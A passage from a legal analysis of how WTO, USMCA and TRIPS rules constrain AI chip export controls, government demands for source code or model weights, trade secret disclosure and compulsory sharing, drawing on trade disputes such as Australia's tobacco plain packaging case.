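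The state may also have evidence that it cannot share. Paragraph (a) lets it withhold intelligence reports, and presumably the results of a classified test of a model. In the Russian case, Canada suggested that a state should at least present what is already public, and the EU suggested that it should explain why it cannot disclose the rest. Svetlicinii and Su fear that panels will end up accepting proof that the goods *could* have a military use, which would greatly weaken the purpose test. Their concern is reasonable because public sources, which were enough to prove a war in Ukraine, will rarely show who is using a rack of chips. By a WTO count from 2023, states had already cited the article for 108 (15%) of the trade restrictions they had notified.

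### A chip ban aimed at a rival

If the United States banned all sales of AI chips to China and had to defend the ban before a panel, clause (iii) would probably not help. The two countries trade on a large scale and have embassies in each other's capitals, and the panel in the Hong Kong case treated this kind of continuing contact as evidence against an emergency. If China blockaded Taiwan, the clause probably would help.

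Clause (ii) is more promising. China's policy of "military–civil fusion" encourages private companies to supply its armed forces directly, so the United States could argue that any large Chinese AI developer is a possible supplier. That would be convincing for a laboratory with army contracts, but a total ban would also stop sales to hospitals and game studios. The United States would have to show that it cannot tell the customers apart, or that chips sold to a game studio tend to end up with the army. A panel might accept this if there were good evidence of resale.

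The actual American rules, which China's pending complaint challenges, are looser than a ban, and some parts fit clause (ii) better than others. The November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems suggests that officials considered who the users were. The January 2026 cap on sales to China limits the number of chips regardless of who buys them, so it is hard to explain as a way to keep chips from an army. The condition that no American order may be delayed looks commercial, and after the Saudi ruling a panel might refuse to excuse it even if it excused the rest.

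China would also quote Jake Sullivan's remark about keeping "as large of a lead as possible" as proof that the real aim was economic. The United States could answer that a lead in AI is a military advantage in itself. That may well be true, but seeking such a lead is close to the long-term planning that negotiators declined to protect in 1947.

A narrower measure would be much easier to defend. In October 2023 the United States put 42 Chinese companies on its Entity List for supplying American chips to Russia's defence industry. Svetlicinii and Su think clause (ii) would justify the listing if the accusation was correct.

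### A worldwide cap on chip sales

A government that wanted to slow AI development everywhere might cap the total number of AI chips its companies could sell abroad. Clause (ii) would cover very little of such a cap, since most buyers would have no link to any military. Clause (iii) would require an emergency that could justify restricting exports to every country at once. The United States made a similar argument for its steel tariffs, citing a worldwide problem to justify imposing them on allies and rivals alike, and the panels rejected it.

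The state might argue that chips sold to a friendly country can reach a hostile one. A panel would then ask why the state did not limit the cap to places where such diversion happens. Article XXI does not require a state to choose the least restrictive measure, but the measure must be a plausible response to the threat, and a cap that applied equally to Iceland and North Korea would be hard to defend as one.

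Paragraph (c) would offer a much better defence if the UN Security Council ordered states to limit chip exports. Svetlicinii and Su mention scholars who would use it to defend Japan's export controls, citing a 2004 resolution on keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. That resolution requires export controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It might support a control on a model that helps to design a pathogen, but hardly a cap on all advanced chips. Either the United States or China could veto a new resolution.

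### A dangerous model from a friendly country

If Japan banned an American model because Japanese testers found that it helps novices make biological weapons, neither clause would seem to apply. The danger might be serious, but relations between Japan and the United States would not have broken down, and selling a chatbot to Japanese consumers does not supply an army.

Japan could rely on an emergency involving a state other than the one bringing the complaint, because the Hong Kong panel did not require the conflict to be between the complaining and defending states. If a hostile government were using the model to prepare an attack on Japan, clause (iii) might apply. Even then, Japan would have to explain how banning sales at home would hinder a foreign government that already had the model.

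It is also unsettled whether Article XXI can excuse a breach of the TBT Agreement, which lists national security among a state's legitimate aims but has no equivalent security exception. Japan would do better to defend its ban as a measure to protect life. It would then have to treat a Japanese model with the same abilities the same way, which the security exception would not require.

### Can an accident that no state intends be an emergency?

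Some of the worst outcomes people fear from frontier AI involve no hostile government. A developer might lose control of a system, or a few people might use a model to start a pandemic. A state that restricts chips or models to prevent such outcomes could easily show an essential security interest. The panel in the Russian case defined these interests as protecting territory and population from external threats and keeping public order at home, and a system built abroad that escaped its developer's control would threaten both.

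Clause (iii) is harder to satisfy, for two reasons. The emergency must be "in international relations", and a dangerous AI system does not by itself disturb relations between states. The state must also act "in time of" the emergency, but AI safety measures are meant to take effect before anything happens. Pagan's complaint about irreparable damage is stronger for AI than for steel, because a country can rebuild its steel industry but cannot recover from some AI accidents.

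A defending state would probably rely on the words "general instability engulfing or surrounding a state" in the Russian ruling, which do not require an enemy. If an AI system had already shut down power grids in several countries, a panel might well find that those words applied. A forecast that this could happen within five years would probably not be enough, even if most experts believed it. Covid-19 raised a similar problem, since no state intended it and it disrupted relations everywhere, but no panel ruled on whether it was an emergency in this sense.

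Fear of an accident could also cause an emergency indirectly. If one government threatened to bomb another's data centre to stop a training run, clause (iii) would probably cover the resulting crisis between the states. So a state that quarrels with a developer's home country has a better defence than one that stays on good terms with it. *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) warns more generally that a government might cut off economic relations just to prove that they had broken down, and restore them years later. That would be particularly harmful for AI, because preventing an accident in another country's laboratory usually takes that country's cooperation.

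The negotiators of 1947 wrote a special exception for one potentially catastrophic technology. Clause (i) lets a state restrict trade in fissionable materials in peacetime, whoever the buyer is, without showing that anyone intends to build a bomb. AI has no such clause, so a state worried about an accident would mostly have to rely on the general exception for protecting life and show that its measure is necessary.

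## Can a state demand source code, algorithms or model weights?

A regulator can test a model from outside by asking it questions, as a customer would. To see how the model works or how the company built it, the regulator has to ask the developer for code, weights or records. The WTO treaties have no rule aimed at such requests, apart from the protection of trade secrets in TRIPS. But many newer trade agreements contain source code clauses, which bar a state from demanding the source code of foreign software. Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer converts into a form it can run.

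Governments began writing these clauses because technology companies complained that countries such as China made them hand over secrets to do business there. But *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) points out that the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States also put the clause in agreements with each other, although nobody accuses them of this practice. They treat it as standard text that will be easier to press on other countries later.

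### Four versions of the clause

| Agreement | What the state may not demand | Does it name algorithms? | Who may still ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 (signed 2018) | Source code of mass-market software, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. Software for critical infrastructure is not covered | No | No regulator, though the clause leaves patent rules alone |
| USMCA (United States, Mexico, Canada), Article 19.16 (2018) | Source code of any software, on the same conditions | Yes | A regulator or court, for a "specific" investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding |
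| EU–UK, Article 207 (2020) | Source code of any software | No | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators protecting "public safety with regard to users online" |
| UK–Ukraine, Article 132-P (2023) | Source code of any software | Yes, in a footnote | A regulator, court or designated conformity assessment body, for an investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding |

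The exceptions have grown as governments have realised they might need to check AI systems. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins et al., 2024) notes that the CPTPP allows a government to order a developer to change its code, but not to make the developer disclose it. The UK–Singapore agreement also exempts checks on whether a company follows codes of conduct and standards.

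The ban has also become broader. The CPTPP and the USMCA apply only when a state makes access to the code a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. If a regulator could fine a developer for refusing access but had to leave the model on the market, the developer's government might struggle to show a breach. The EU–UK and UK–Ukraine clauses have no such limit, so they would also cover a demand enforced only by a fine.

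All four clauses protect only software owned by a person or company from another party to the agreement. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States has binding clauses of this kind with few countries, mainly Canada, Mexico and Japan. It has none with the EU, so EU officials do not breach such a clause when they ask OpenAI for source code under the AI Act. The United Kingdom is also free to ask for source code, unless a company from the EU or another partner country owns it.

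### What the North American clause forbids

Canada is the country most likely to face this problem, because it has a source code clause with the United States and no AI law yet. The problem could arise if Canada required its AI safety institute to test every frontier model before release and the institute asked OpenAI for source code.

The clause, printed in the International Trade Administration's *Chapter 19 Digital Trade* (2023), forbids Canada to require "the transfer of, or access to" the code. The ban also covers inspections at OpenAI's offices, because reading the code there is still access. The word "use" probably extends the clause to models that Canadians reach online and never install.

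The chapter does not apply to government procurement, so a Canadian ministry could insist on seeing a model's code before buying the model. It also excludes information that a government, or someone acting for it, holds or processes, and any measure for collecting that information. Canada might argue that any code its institute collects becomes information held by the government, which would put the institute's request outside the chapter. A panel would probably reject this argument because it would make the source code clause's own exception for regulators pointless.

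### Does a routine test count as a "specific" examination?

That exception lets a regulatory body require code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks. Irion reads it as covering case-by-case enforcement, mostly after a product is on the market, and concludes that laws requiring certification before sale would conflict with the clause. A commentary in the Canadian magazine Policy Options goes further, arguing that regulators can ask for code only after harm has occurred and someone has complained.

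The text does not limit inspections to cases of suspected wrongdoing. Health inspectors visit restaurants that nobody has complained about, and bank examiners work to a schedule. A test of one named model is also "specific" in the ordinary sense. But if every developer had to hand over its code before release, access would be a condition of sale, which the clause forbids, and an exception that allowed this would leave very little of the rule.

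Canada's position would therefore depend on how it wrote the law. A requirement to file the code of every new model would probably be a breach. Canada would have a reasonable case if the institute tested all models from outside and asked for code only when it could not otherwise answer a question about a particular result. The AI Act also allows access to the source code of high-risk systems only as a last resort.

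Routine testing would be legally safer under the UK–Ukraine agreement, which leaves out the word "specific" and names conformity assessment bodies, which usually check products before sale. But the agreement does not define those bodies, and Jones and colleagues worry that private auditors may not count. The USMCA exception does not mention auditors. Even Canada's safety institute might not qualify as a "regulatory body" if Parliament gave it no enforcement powers.

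### Can the other exceptions fill the gap?

If the exception for regulators did not apply, Canada could invoke the USMCA's general exceptions. These incorporate some of the GATS exceptions, including those for public order and the protection of human life, so Canada would have to pass the necessity test that the Appellate Body applied to American gambling laws. Mitchell, Let and Tang, whom Jones and colleagues quote, advise regulators to limit source code demands to systems that pose a high risk to these interests. A law limited to frontier models would fit that advice better than one covering all hiring software.

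The United States would probably name outside testing as a less restrictive alternative, and Canada would have to show why it was not enough. Jones and colleagues cite research that found auditors can assess a system more thoroughly when they can see its inner workings, and warn that weak audits can create false confidence. But much of the access they describe is to weights and to the model's internal activity as it runs. The code that runs a large language model is often fairly generic, and a panel might doubt that reading it would reveal whether the model can help design a nerve agent. Training code could reveal more, such as whether the developer had trained the model to do well on a safety test.

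The security exception may be Canada's best defence, because the USMCA version, unlike GATT's, does not list the circumstances in which it applies. Canada could invoke it for a model that might help someone build a weapon. The United States would find it hard to object, because it has long argued that panels may not review such claims. Canada would find it much harder to invoke the exception in good faith for an audit of bias in hiring.

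The clause in the EU–UK agreement confirms that the general and security exceptions can cover certification procedures. A state would still have to meet the conditions of those exceptions, and the security exception has a list of qualifying circumstances like GATT's. The separate exception for "public safety with regard to users online" might help, but it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot that endangers only people who don't use it.

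### Are model weights source code?

None of these agreements defines source code. A panel would give the term its ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Irion starts from a dictionary definition, "a program in a source language", and argues that it includes machine-written code. Weights do not fit this definition well, because they are numbers produced in training and are not written in a programming language.

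Jones and colleagues are less confident that "source code" has an ordinary meaning. Computer scientists told them that their field has no settled definition of the term, and that people often use "code" for machine learning models too. They therefore think a panel could reasonably extend the clause to algorithms, training data and datasets.

The USMCA also protects algorithms, but only those "expressed in" the source code it covers. It defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result". Running a model fits that definition, and the weights help to determine the result. But the source code typically tells the computer to multiply its inputs by the weights, which are numbers stored in a separate file.

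A developer's government could reply that the clause exists to protect valuable secrets, and that the weights are worth more than the code. It could also cite the WTO ruling on online music, which let the meaning of a generic term change with technology. But the same chapter defines "digital product" to include anything "digitally encoded" for commercial sale, and the negotiators did not use this much broader term in the source code clause.

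The industry seems unsure whether the current USMCA clause covers model weights. CCIA (2025), a trade association for large technology companies, has asked for a new AI annex to the USMCA that would stop governments from requiring disclosure of weights before a company may market an AI application. This does not prove that the current clause leaves weights out, since lawyers often ask for confirmation of what they already believe. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), a guide for trade compliance staff, notes that the clause does not expressly address weights or training data, and reports finding no completed panel report on the chapter. The clause is probably better read as not covering weights, but a government that relied on that reading would be taking a risk.

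| What the regulator asks for | Does the USMCA clause cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Code used to train or run the model | Yes | It is source code |
| A written account of the training method | Unclear | It could reveal an algorithm that the code also expresses |
| Weights | Probably not | They are numbers stored apart from the code |
| The system prompt, meaning the developer's standing instructions to the model | Probably not | It is usually in ordinary language, although it does instruct a computer |
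| Permission to question the model | Probably not | The tester sees answers, not code |
| Training data, compute totals and incident reports | Probably not | They are data and business records |

Under the UK–Ukraine agreement, a British regulator could ask a Ukrainian developer to describe its training method in writing. A footnote in the agreement protects an algorithm embedded in source code but excludes "the expression of that algorithm in any other form, including in prose".

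Irion would answer the question about testing differently, because an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query a model, is itself written in source code. Irion therefore argues that a law opening APIs to researchers would conflict with the clause. This seems too broad, since someone who queries a model through an API gets no more access to the API's code than a visitor to a website gets to the website's code. Irion's argument is stronger when a law requires the developer to hand over the API's code.

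If the table is right, the clause does not block disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require documents and incident reports. Even if these laws required source code, the USMCA would protect only Canadian and Mexican owners.

### Do these clauses protect secrets or prevent audits?

Supporters of source code clauses argue that companies will not sell software abroad if they may have to reveal how it works. *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago*, by ITIF, a think tank that favours stronger digital trade rules, credits the USMCA clause with protecting intellectual property from forced disclosure. CCIA adds that countries outside North America have copied such rules in their own agreements, and that there is no credible evidence that the rules have blocked reasonable laws in the United States. Even if that is true, the American experience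 is weak evidence about other countries, because the clause protects only foreign-owned software and most of the leading developers that the United States might regulate are American.

Jones and colleagues doubt that the clauses prevent much forced disclosure, because the governments known for demanding code have not signed agreements that contain them. A company also cannot normally enforce the clause itself when a government demands its code, and might do better under domestic trade secret law.

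They also report, as an example of a drawback, that the EU reduced its regulatory ambitions while drafting the AI Act in order to stay consistent with the source code clauses in its trade agreements. This explains the limits on access to code in the final Act more directly than China's questions in the TBT Committee do. It also suggests that a clause can affect a law without any litigation, though a legislature that checks its treaties before passing a law is doing what those treaties require.

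Irion's best example of the value of code review is the Volkswagen scandal, in which American academics found the section of software that cheated emissions tests. Under the USMCA, a regulator could still obtain code for an investigation like that one. The clause would be a bigger obstacle to checking every car for such code before anyone suspected a problem.

Regulators have a stronger case for access to weights, but also more reason for caution. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Review* argues that auditors may need them to find security flaws and dangerous behaviour before they cause harm. But anyone who steals the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards, so every regulator that holds a copy is another target for thieves. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining the weights on the developer's computers. However, if a panel decided that weights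 were source code, even this inspection would count as "access".

### Data flows and the location of computers

Weights that fall outside the source code clause may still come under the USMCA's rule on data. Article 19.11 forbids a state to restrict electronic transfers of information across borders when they are for the business of a company that the chapter protects. Weights are information, so Canada would probably breach the article if it stopped an American company from moving a model trained in Quebec to the company's servers in Texas, unless an exception applied.

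The USMCA article allows restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public policy objective. But under a footnote, this exception doesn't cover a measure that treats transfers differently "solely on the basis that they are cross-border" and so puts the other country's service suppliers at a disadvantage. A Canadian export control on model weights would treat a transfer to Texas differently from one to Ontario, so Canada would probably need to rely on the security exception. The USMCA limits such controls much more than WTO law does, since GATS hardly limits them.

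Article 19.12 forbids a state to require a company to use or locate servers in its territory as a condition of doing business there. A government might want to impose that requirement so that its inspectors could reach the chips. Canada could license training runs that take place in Canada, since developers would remain free to train elsewhere. But it would need to rely on an exception to require every model offered to Canadians to run on Canadian servers.

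The CPTPP's ban on requiring local computing facilities has an exception for public policy, but the USMCA's does not. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada Gazette, Part I, Volume 154, Number 34* (2020) takes the view that the general exceptions can still justify a rule on where servers are located. It adds that a government may limit a subsidy or tax credit to companies that build their computing facilities in its territory. Paying developers to train models locally is therefore much safer legally than requiring them to do so.

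Policy Options warns that Quebec could breach Article 19.12 by attaching data rules to the electricity it supplies to data centres. Whether it would do so seems to depend on the rule. A requirement to report large training runs would not dictate where servers are located, but a requirement that operators keep all their customers' data in Quebec would be much easier to challenge.

### How source code dropped out of the WTO talks

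The United States, once one of the strongest supporters of these rules, withdrew its support in October 2023 for proposals on source code, data flows and server location in the WTO's e-commerce talks, saying it needed room to regulate technology. According to Jones and colleagues, New Zealand had also stopped negotiating source code clauses after a tribunal that hears Māori claims found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address concerns about biased algorithms. Neither decision removed the clauses already in force.

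In 2024, negotiators in Geneva settled on a narrower text, the E-Commerce Agreement, which has no source code clause. ITIF calls it much weaker than the USMCA chapter because it neither guarantees free data flows nor bans rules on where companies must store data. A state bound only by this agreement and the main WTO treaties would face no specific ban on demanding source code, though TRIPS would still protect trade secrets.

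Adding the *Agreement on Electronic Commerce* to the WTO's treaties requires consensus, and India is among the members that have objected. In March 2026, 67 members adopted an interim way to bring it into effect among themselves. An earlier draft states that the agreement creates no rights or obligations for WTO members that have not accepted it. Governments still have to approve it at home. Switzerland opened a consultation in October that runs until 28 January 2027, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *WTO*.

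### What the United States wants now

The Trump administration has pursued digital rules mainly through bilateral deals backed by tariffs. Under an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to make American companies transfer or give access to technology, source code or "other proprietary knowledge", a phrase that would easily cover model weights, as a condition of doing business there. The agreement's future has looked uncertain since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Malaysia to negotiate. The EU's August 2025 joint statement with the United States was less specific. It included a promise not to adopt network usage fees, which internet providers would charge online services, but no source code clause.

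On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the USMCA in its present form, which triggered yearly reviews. The agreement runs until July 2036, and White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* says all its obligations remain in force. Canada suspended its talks with the United States in August. As of mid-October, ICPA had found no published American proposal on source code or weights.

Policy Options treats CCIA's proposed annex as a guide to what American negotiators will ask for. It notes that the US Trade Representative's March 2026 report on trade barriers named Canada's plans for a "sovereign cloud", a system to keep government data under Canadian control, a few months after CCIA had filed similar complaints. This single overlap does not show that the US government will adopt the annex. The annex also faces opposition in Congress, where Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative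 Jan Schakowsky want the source code clause removed (letter from the Office of Rep. Schakowsky, 2026).

If the three governments adopted the annex, they would also have to avoid "arbitrary numerical thresholds" of compute or users that disadvantage particular suppliers, and accept the results of AI conformity assessments carried out in each other's territory. Canada might then have to accept an American test of an American model. The rule on thresholds would also apply to the United States, where California and New York already use a numerical threshold.

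Canada repealed its digital services tax under American pressure, though no panel had decided whether the tax breached the USMCA. The tax fell mainly on large American companies. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would drop the tax as part of wider trade talks with the United States, and the repeal became law in March 2026.

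## Do intellectual property treaties limit compulsory disclosure?

A government that objects to a disclosure law but has no source code clause to rely on can invoke Article 39 of TRIPS, which protects "undisclosed information". The article binds every WTO member and covers trade secrets of any kind.

### What Article 39 protects

Under the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (1994), information qualifies for protection if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. "Secret" means that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it.

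The weights of a closed model qualify as trade secrets under Article 39 of the TRIPS Agreement if the developer takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A training method can qualify even if every technique in it has been published, because the article also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known parts. Safety test results are less certain to qualify. Although a bad result may embarrass the company, it has commercial value as a secret only if rivals could learn something useful from it.

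The state must give companies a legal way to prevent others from disclosing, acquiring or using such information without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives examples of things a competitor or former employee might do, such as breaching a contract or a confidence, or acquiring a secret while knowing that someone broke a confidence to get it. The article also presents the duty as part of protection against unfair competition, and a regulator checking a file to see whether a model is safe is not competing with anyone.

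Jones and colleagues conclude that intellectual property rights are private rights and so do not interfere with a state's power to regulate. They suggest that the United Kingdom stop negotiating source code clauses and rely on Article 39 instead, because it leaves regulators more room. Their view seems right for disclosure to a regulator. But Article 39 would protect very little if a state could order companies to publish any secret simply because a legislature is not a competitor.

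No WTO tribunal seems to have interpreted the article. The EU cited it in a 2018 complaint about Chinese rules that pressed foreign companies to transfer technology, but China amended some of the rules the following year and no panel heard the case.

### The stricter rule for medicines and farm chemicals

Article 39.3 covers test data that companies must submit before they can sell medicines or farm chemicals containing new chemical entities. Governments must protect this data from unfair commercial use. They must also keep it secret unless disclosure is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to prevent unfair commercial use. Drug companies spend heavily on trials, and a rival could use the results to get its own version approved without repeating them.

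The special rule names only two kinds of product, and a panel could not add a third, although a rival could also benefit from a developer's safety tests. The rule may help AI regulators. If the general rule in Article 39 already stopped governments from publishing what companies submit, the negotiators would have had little reason to add a special rule for medicines. A complainant could reply that they added it to cover data that might not qualify as a trade secret. But even this stricter rule allows disclosure to protect the public, so it would be odd if the general rule forbade a regulator to warn people about a dangerous model.

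### Reports, safety frameworks and training data

A law that requires developers to report confidentially to a regulator is unlikely to breach Article 39 of TRIPS. The risk is that the reported information later reaches a competitor. If the regulator hires an expert from a rival developer and the expert passes on the report's contents, that is a breach of confidence, and the state's law must let the reporting company act against it. A government that owns an AI company needs to be especially careful, because if the regulator shares a secret with that company, it has disclosed the secret to a competitor. TRIPS also has its own national treatment and most-favoured-nation rules, so a state may not protect its own developers' secrets better than those of foreign developers.

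California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also require developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. Publication ends secrecy permanently, but much of a framework has little value as a secret. A rival gains almost nothing from learning which committee approves a release, for example. Exact test questions and safeguard designs are more valuable, and SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which makes it harder to challenge than a law without such a clause would be.

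The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, mainly so that copyright holders can find out whether a developer used their work. In the Commission's template, large developers must list the 10% of website domains from which they copied the most. This list comes closer to a trade secret, because developers compete on their choice and mixture of data. The United States could argue that the EU is forcing American companies to reveal part of how they train their models.

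The EU could answer that obeying a statute is not a commercial practice, let alone a dishonest one, and that a list of domains does not show how the developer filtered the data or how much weight it gave each source. The EU would probably win, but its case would be weaker if it required developers to publish the exact proportion of each source or the dataset itself, because copyright holders need much less information to look for their work.

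### What the public interest clauses add

TRIPS has a security exception but no general exceptions like those in GATT, so a state that breached Article 39 could not defend itself by showing that its law was necessary to protect life. It would have to raise the public interest earlier, when the panel interprets the article.

Articles 7 and 8 of TRIPS help governments defend compulsory disclosure. Under Article 7, protecting intellectual property should contribute to innovation and the spread of technology "in a manner conducive to social and economic welfare". Article 8 lets members adopt measures necessary to protect public health, or to promote the public interest in sectors vital to their development. These measures must be consistent with the rest of TRIPS, so Article 8 cannot excuse a breach.

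Canada relied on both articles in a dispute with the EU over medicines. Its law let generic drug makers use an invention before its patent expired to apply for marketing approval, and also let them stockpile the drug before expiry to sell as soon as the patent ended. In 2000 a panel accepted the exception for marketing approval and rejected the one for stockpiling, as UNCTAD's *Canada-Patent Protection of Pharmaceutical Products* records. The panel said that it had to bear the two articles in mind, but that it would not renegotiate the balance the negotiators had already struck by attaching conditions to patent exceptions.

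In 2001 WTO ministers declared at Doha that members should read every provision of TRIPS in light of its objectives and principles. Articles 7 and 8, which set out those objectives and principles, later helped Australia's defence in a WTO dispute more than they had helped Canada's in an earlier one.

### Australia's plain cigarette packets

In 2011 Australia became the first country to require plain packaging for tobacco. The law, in force since December 2012, bans logos, brand images and promotional text, and allows brand names only in a standard font, size and colour. Related rules require health warnings to cover 75% of the front of the pack and 90% of the back, according to *The Australia* (2021), a guide from the McCabe Centre, a health law body that receives Australian government funding.

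Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained to the WTO about Australia's restrictions on tobacco packaging. Honduras asked for consultations in April 2012, according to Kelley Drye's *WTO Declines to Find Australia’s Tobacco Product Packaging Restrictions Inconsistent*. Ukraine dropped out in 2015. Another 35 members took part as third parties, and the McCabe Centre says the total number of participating states was a record. Tobacco companies helped pay some of the complainants' legal costs, so a company that cannot sue at the WTO may still find a government willing to do it.

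The complainants argued under the TBT Agreement that plain packaging restricted trade more than necessary. The panel found that it had helped to reduce smoking, and that it restricted trade because less smoking meant fewer tobacco imports. The complainants proposed several alternatives, including higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, but the panel thought these would contribute less to Australia's aim. According to *Australia*, a WTO case summary, the Appellate Body found that the panel was wrong about this, but that the error did not matter because the alternatives would not have restricted trade less. A tax that reduced smoking as much would also reduce imports as much. By the same reasoning, a state that requires warnings on AI products could argue that lost sales show the warnings are working.

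The Appellate Body also found that the panel had treated the complainants unfairly by criticising their economic evidence on statistical grounds they had no proper chance to answer. It did not think this changed the result. A dispute about AI evaluations could raise the same problem, since panels would probably rely on technical experts for much of their analysis.

The complainants' main argument under TRIPS, as Honduras put it, was that a trademark which never appears on a pack loses its power to distinguish the product, so its owner will win fewer cases against imitators. The Appellate Body held that a trademark gives its owner a right to stop others from using similar signs, but no right to use the mark. To show a breach, Honduras would have had to prove that Australian law no longer let owners act against imitators.

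Honduras also relied on Article 20, which bars special requirements that "unjustifiably" encumber the use of a trademark. The Appellate Body held that this word gives states more freedom than "necessary" would. A panel may consider how far the rule restricts the mark, the reasons for the rule, and whether those reasons support the restriction, but it need not ask whether a milder rule would have worked. The reasons need not concern the trademark itself, and the Appellate Body cited Article 8 to show that they can include public health.

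The panel ruled for Australia on every claim in June 2018, and the Appellate Body upheld the result in June 2020. According to Third World Network, this was the Appellate Body's last report before it stopped working. The law stayed in force throughout the dispute.

Zhou (2020), in *What the WTO Appellate Body decision on plain packaging means*, concludes from the ruling that TRIPS protects intellectual property to serve particular policy ends, not for its own sake. KEI, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, regrets in *While a major victory for Australia and public health* (2020) that the Appellate Body did not decide the legal status of the Doha declaration. But KEI expects the Appellate Body's reading of Articles 7 and 8 to matter beyond health, including in sectors vital to a country's technological development. AI could well be such a sector. The two articles helped Australia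 because the word "unjustifiably" is open to interpretation, and "honest commercial practices" in Article 39 is nearly as open.

### Can a state destroy the value of intellectual property?

The ruling strongly supports states that restrict AI models. A patent on a training method lets its owner stop others from using the method, but it does not give the owner a right to train models with it. A state could therefore ban a model without breaching TRIPS, even if the ban made the developer's patents and copyrights worthless. One possible exception is patent owners' right to "conclude licensing contracts" under Article 28, which China invokes in its complaint about American chip controls.

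Mitchell and Samlidis (2021), in *The Implications of the WTO Tobacco Plain Packaging Disputes*, expect the ruling to influence investment law too. Investment treaties protect the value of a business as well as its right to exclude competitors, so a company may have a better claim under them, although Philip Morris lost its arbitrations over tobacco packaging.

This reasoning makes compulsory publication harder to defend than a ban. After Australia's law took effect, Philip Morris could still sue anyone who copied its logo. If a government order makes a developer's weights public, the developer has no secret left to protect and loses the right to exclude others that the Appellate Body said TRIPS guarantees. Article 39 also has no word like "unjustifiably" that would let a panel weigh the state's reasons directly.

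### Copyright and training data

TRIPS incorporates most of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, and treats computer programs as literary works. The Convention forbids states to make foreign authors' rights depend on a formality such as registration. A state therefore could not take away a foreign developer's copyright in its code for refusing to deposit the code with a regulator, though it could fine the developer or keep its product off the market.

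The ban on formalities also affects laws on AI training. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the copyright holder has opted out. Some scholars consider the opt-out a formality, because authors who do nothing lose control over this use. Others reply that authors keep their copyright and the opt-out only limits an exception to it. No tribunal has decided the question.

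Exceptions to copyright must also pass a "three-step test". They must be confined to special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the copyright holder's legitimate interests. In 2000 a panel ruled against an American law that let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying, partly because the exemption covered most of the country's bars and restaurants and so was not confined to special cases. A law that let any company train on any work for any purpose might fail for the same reason, and the risk of failing the test is greater now that publishers sell licences for training.

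A law that restricts training raises fewer problems, because TRIPS sets only a minimum level of protection and states may go further if they treat foreign authors equally. Safety rules rarely affect copyright. For example, publishing a summary of training data doesn't involve copying anyone's work. Requiring developers to give the regulator the whole dataset would involve copying, but a copy that only safety inspectors can see should easily pass the three-step test.

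### Could a state make developers share their technology?

A government might want to order a leading developer to share its weights with other companies, so that no one company becomes too powerful, or to share a safety method that all developers should use. States often do something similar with patents by granting a compulsory licence, which lets someone use an invention without the owner's consent. The TRIPS rules on compulsory licensing depend on the kind of right involved.

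| What the state orders a company to share | What TRIPS says |
|---|---|
| A patented safety method | The state may license it case by case, if it pays the owner adequately and allows an independent review. The user must first try to negotiate, except in an emergency, for public non-commercial use, or to remedy anti-competitive conduct |
| A patented chip technology | The state may license it only for public non-commercial use or to remedy anti-competitive conduct |
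| Code under copyright | Copying without consent must pass the three-step test |
| Secret weights or methods | TRIPS has no rule on compulsory licences, but Article 39 applies |

A compulsory licence for a patent lifts only a legal barrier, because the owner had to describe the invention publicly to get the patent. A compulsory licence for a secret forces the owner to disclose it, and ending the licence does not undo the disclosure. An order to give secret weights to a competitor therefore looks more like a breach of secrecy than a compulsory licence. The state could argue that the competitor acquires the weights lawfully, without breaking any confidence. The developer's government could answer that the competitor still gets the secret without the developer's consent, which is what Article 39 exists to prevent.

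In October 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend several parts of TRIPS so that more companies could make vaccines and treatments. These parts included Article 39, which protects undisclosed information. The proposal suggests that some governments saw Article 39 as a possible obstacle to forced sharing of know-how, although no tribunal has ruled that it is one. The waiver that members agreed to in 2022 dealt almost entirely with patents.

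A finding that the developer had abused its market power would help the state defend compulsory disclosure, since Article 8 accepts that states may need to prevent the abuse of intellectual property. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their server software work with Windows. Microsoft objected that some of this information was a valuable trade secret. An EU court upheld the order in 2007, and no government challenged it at the WTO.

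An order to share a safety method could be fairly narrow. The state could pay the developer, allow recipients to use the method only for safety, and make them sign a confidentiality agreement, so that the developer could still sue anyone who misused it. Model weights are harder to share this way because a recipient could use them for far more than safety. The state could also avoid Article 39 by buying the method or by making sharing a condition of a research grant, since the developer would then have consented.

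## Can an AI company claim compensation for a safety rule?

Investment treaties let a developer claim damages from a state without help from the developer's own government. Three arbitrators usually decide the claim, and each side chooses one.

No tribunal seems to have decided a case about an AI safety rule. *Technology-Based Disputes and Investment Treaty Arbitration* (Lightfoot, Nascimbene and Kryvoi, 2026), a report for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) and the law firm Cooley, finds relatively few claims by technology companies, and most of those were not about new regulation. The best evidence comes from cases about fuel, tobacco, medicines and mining.

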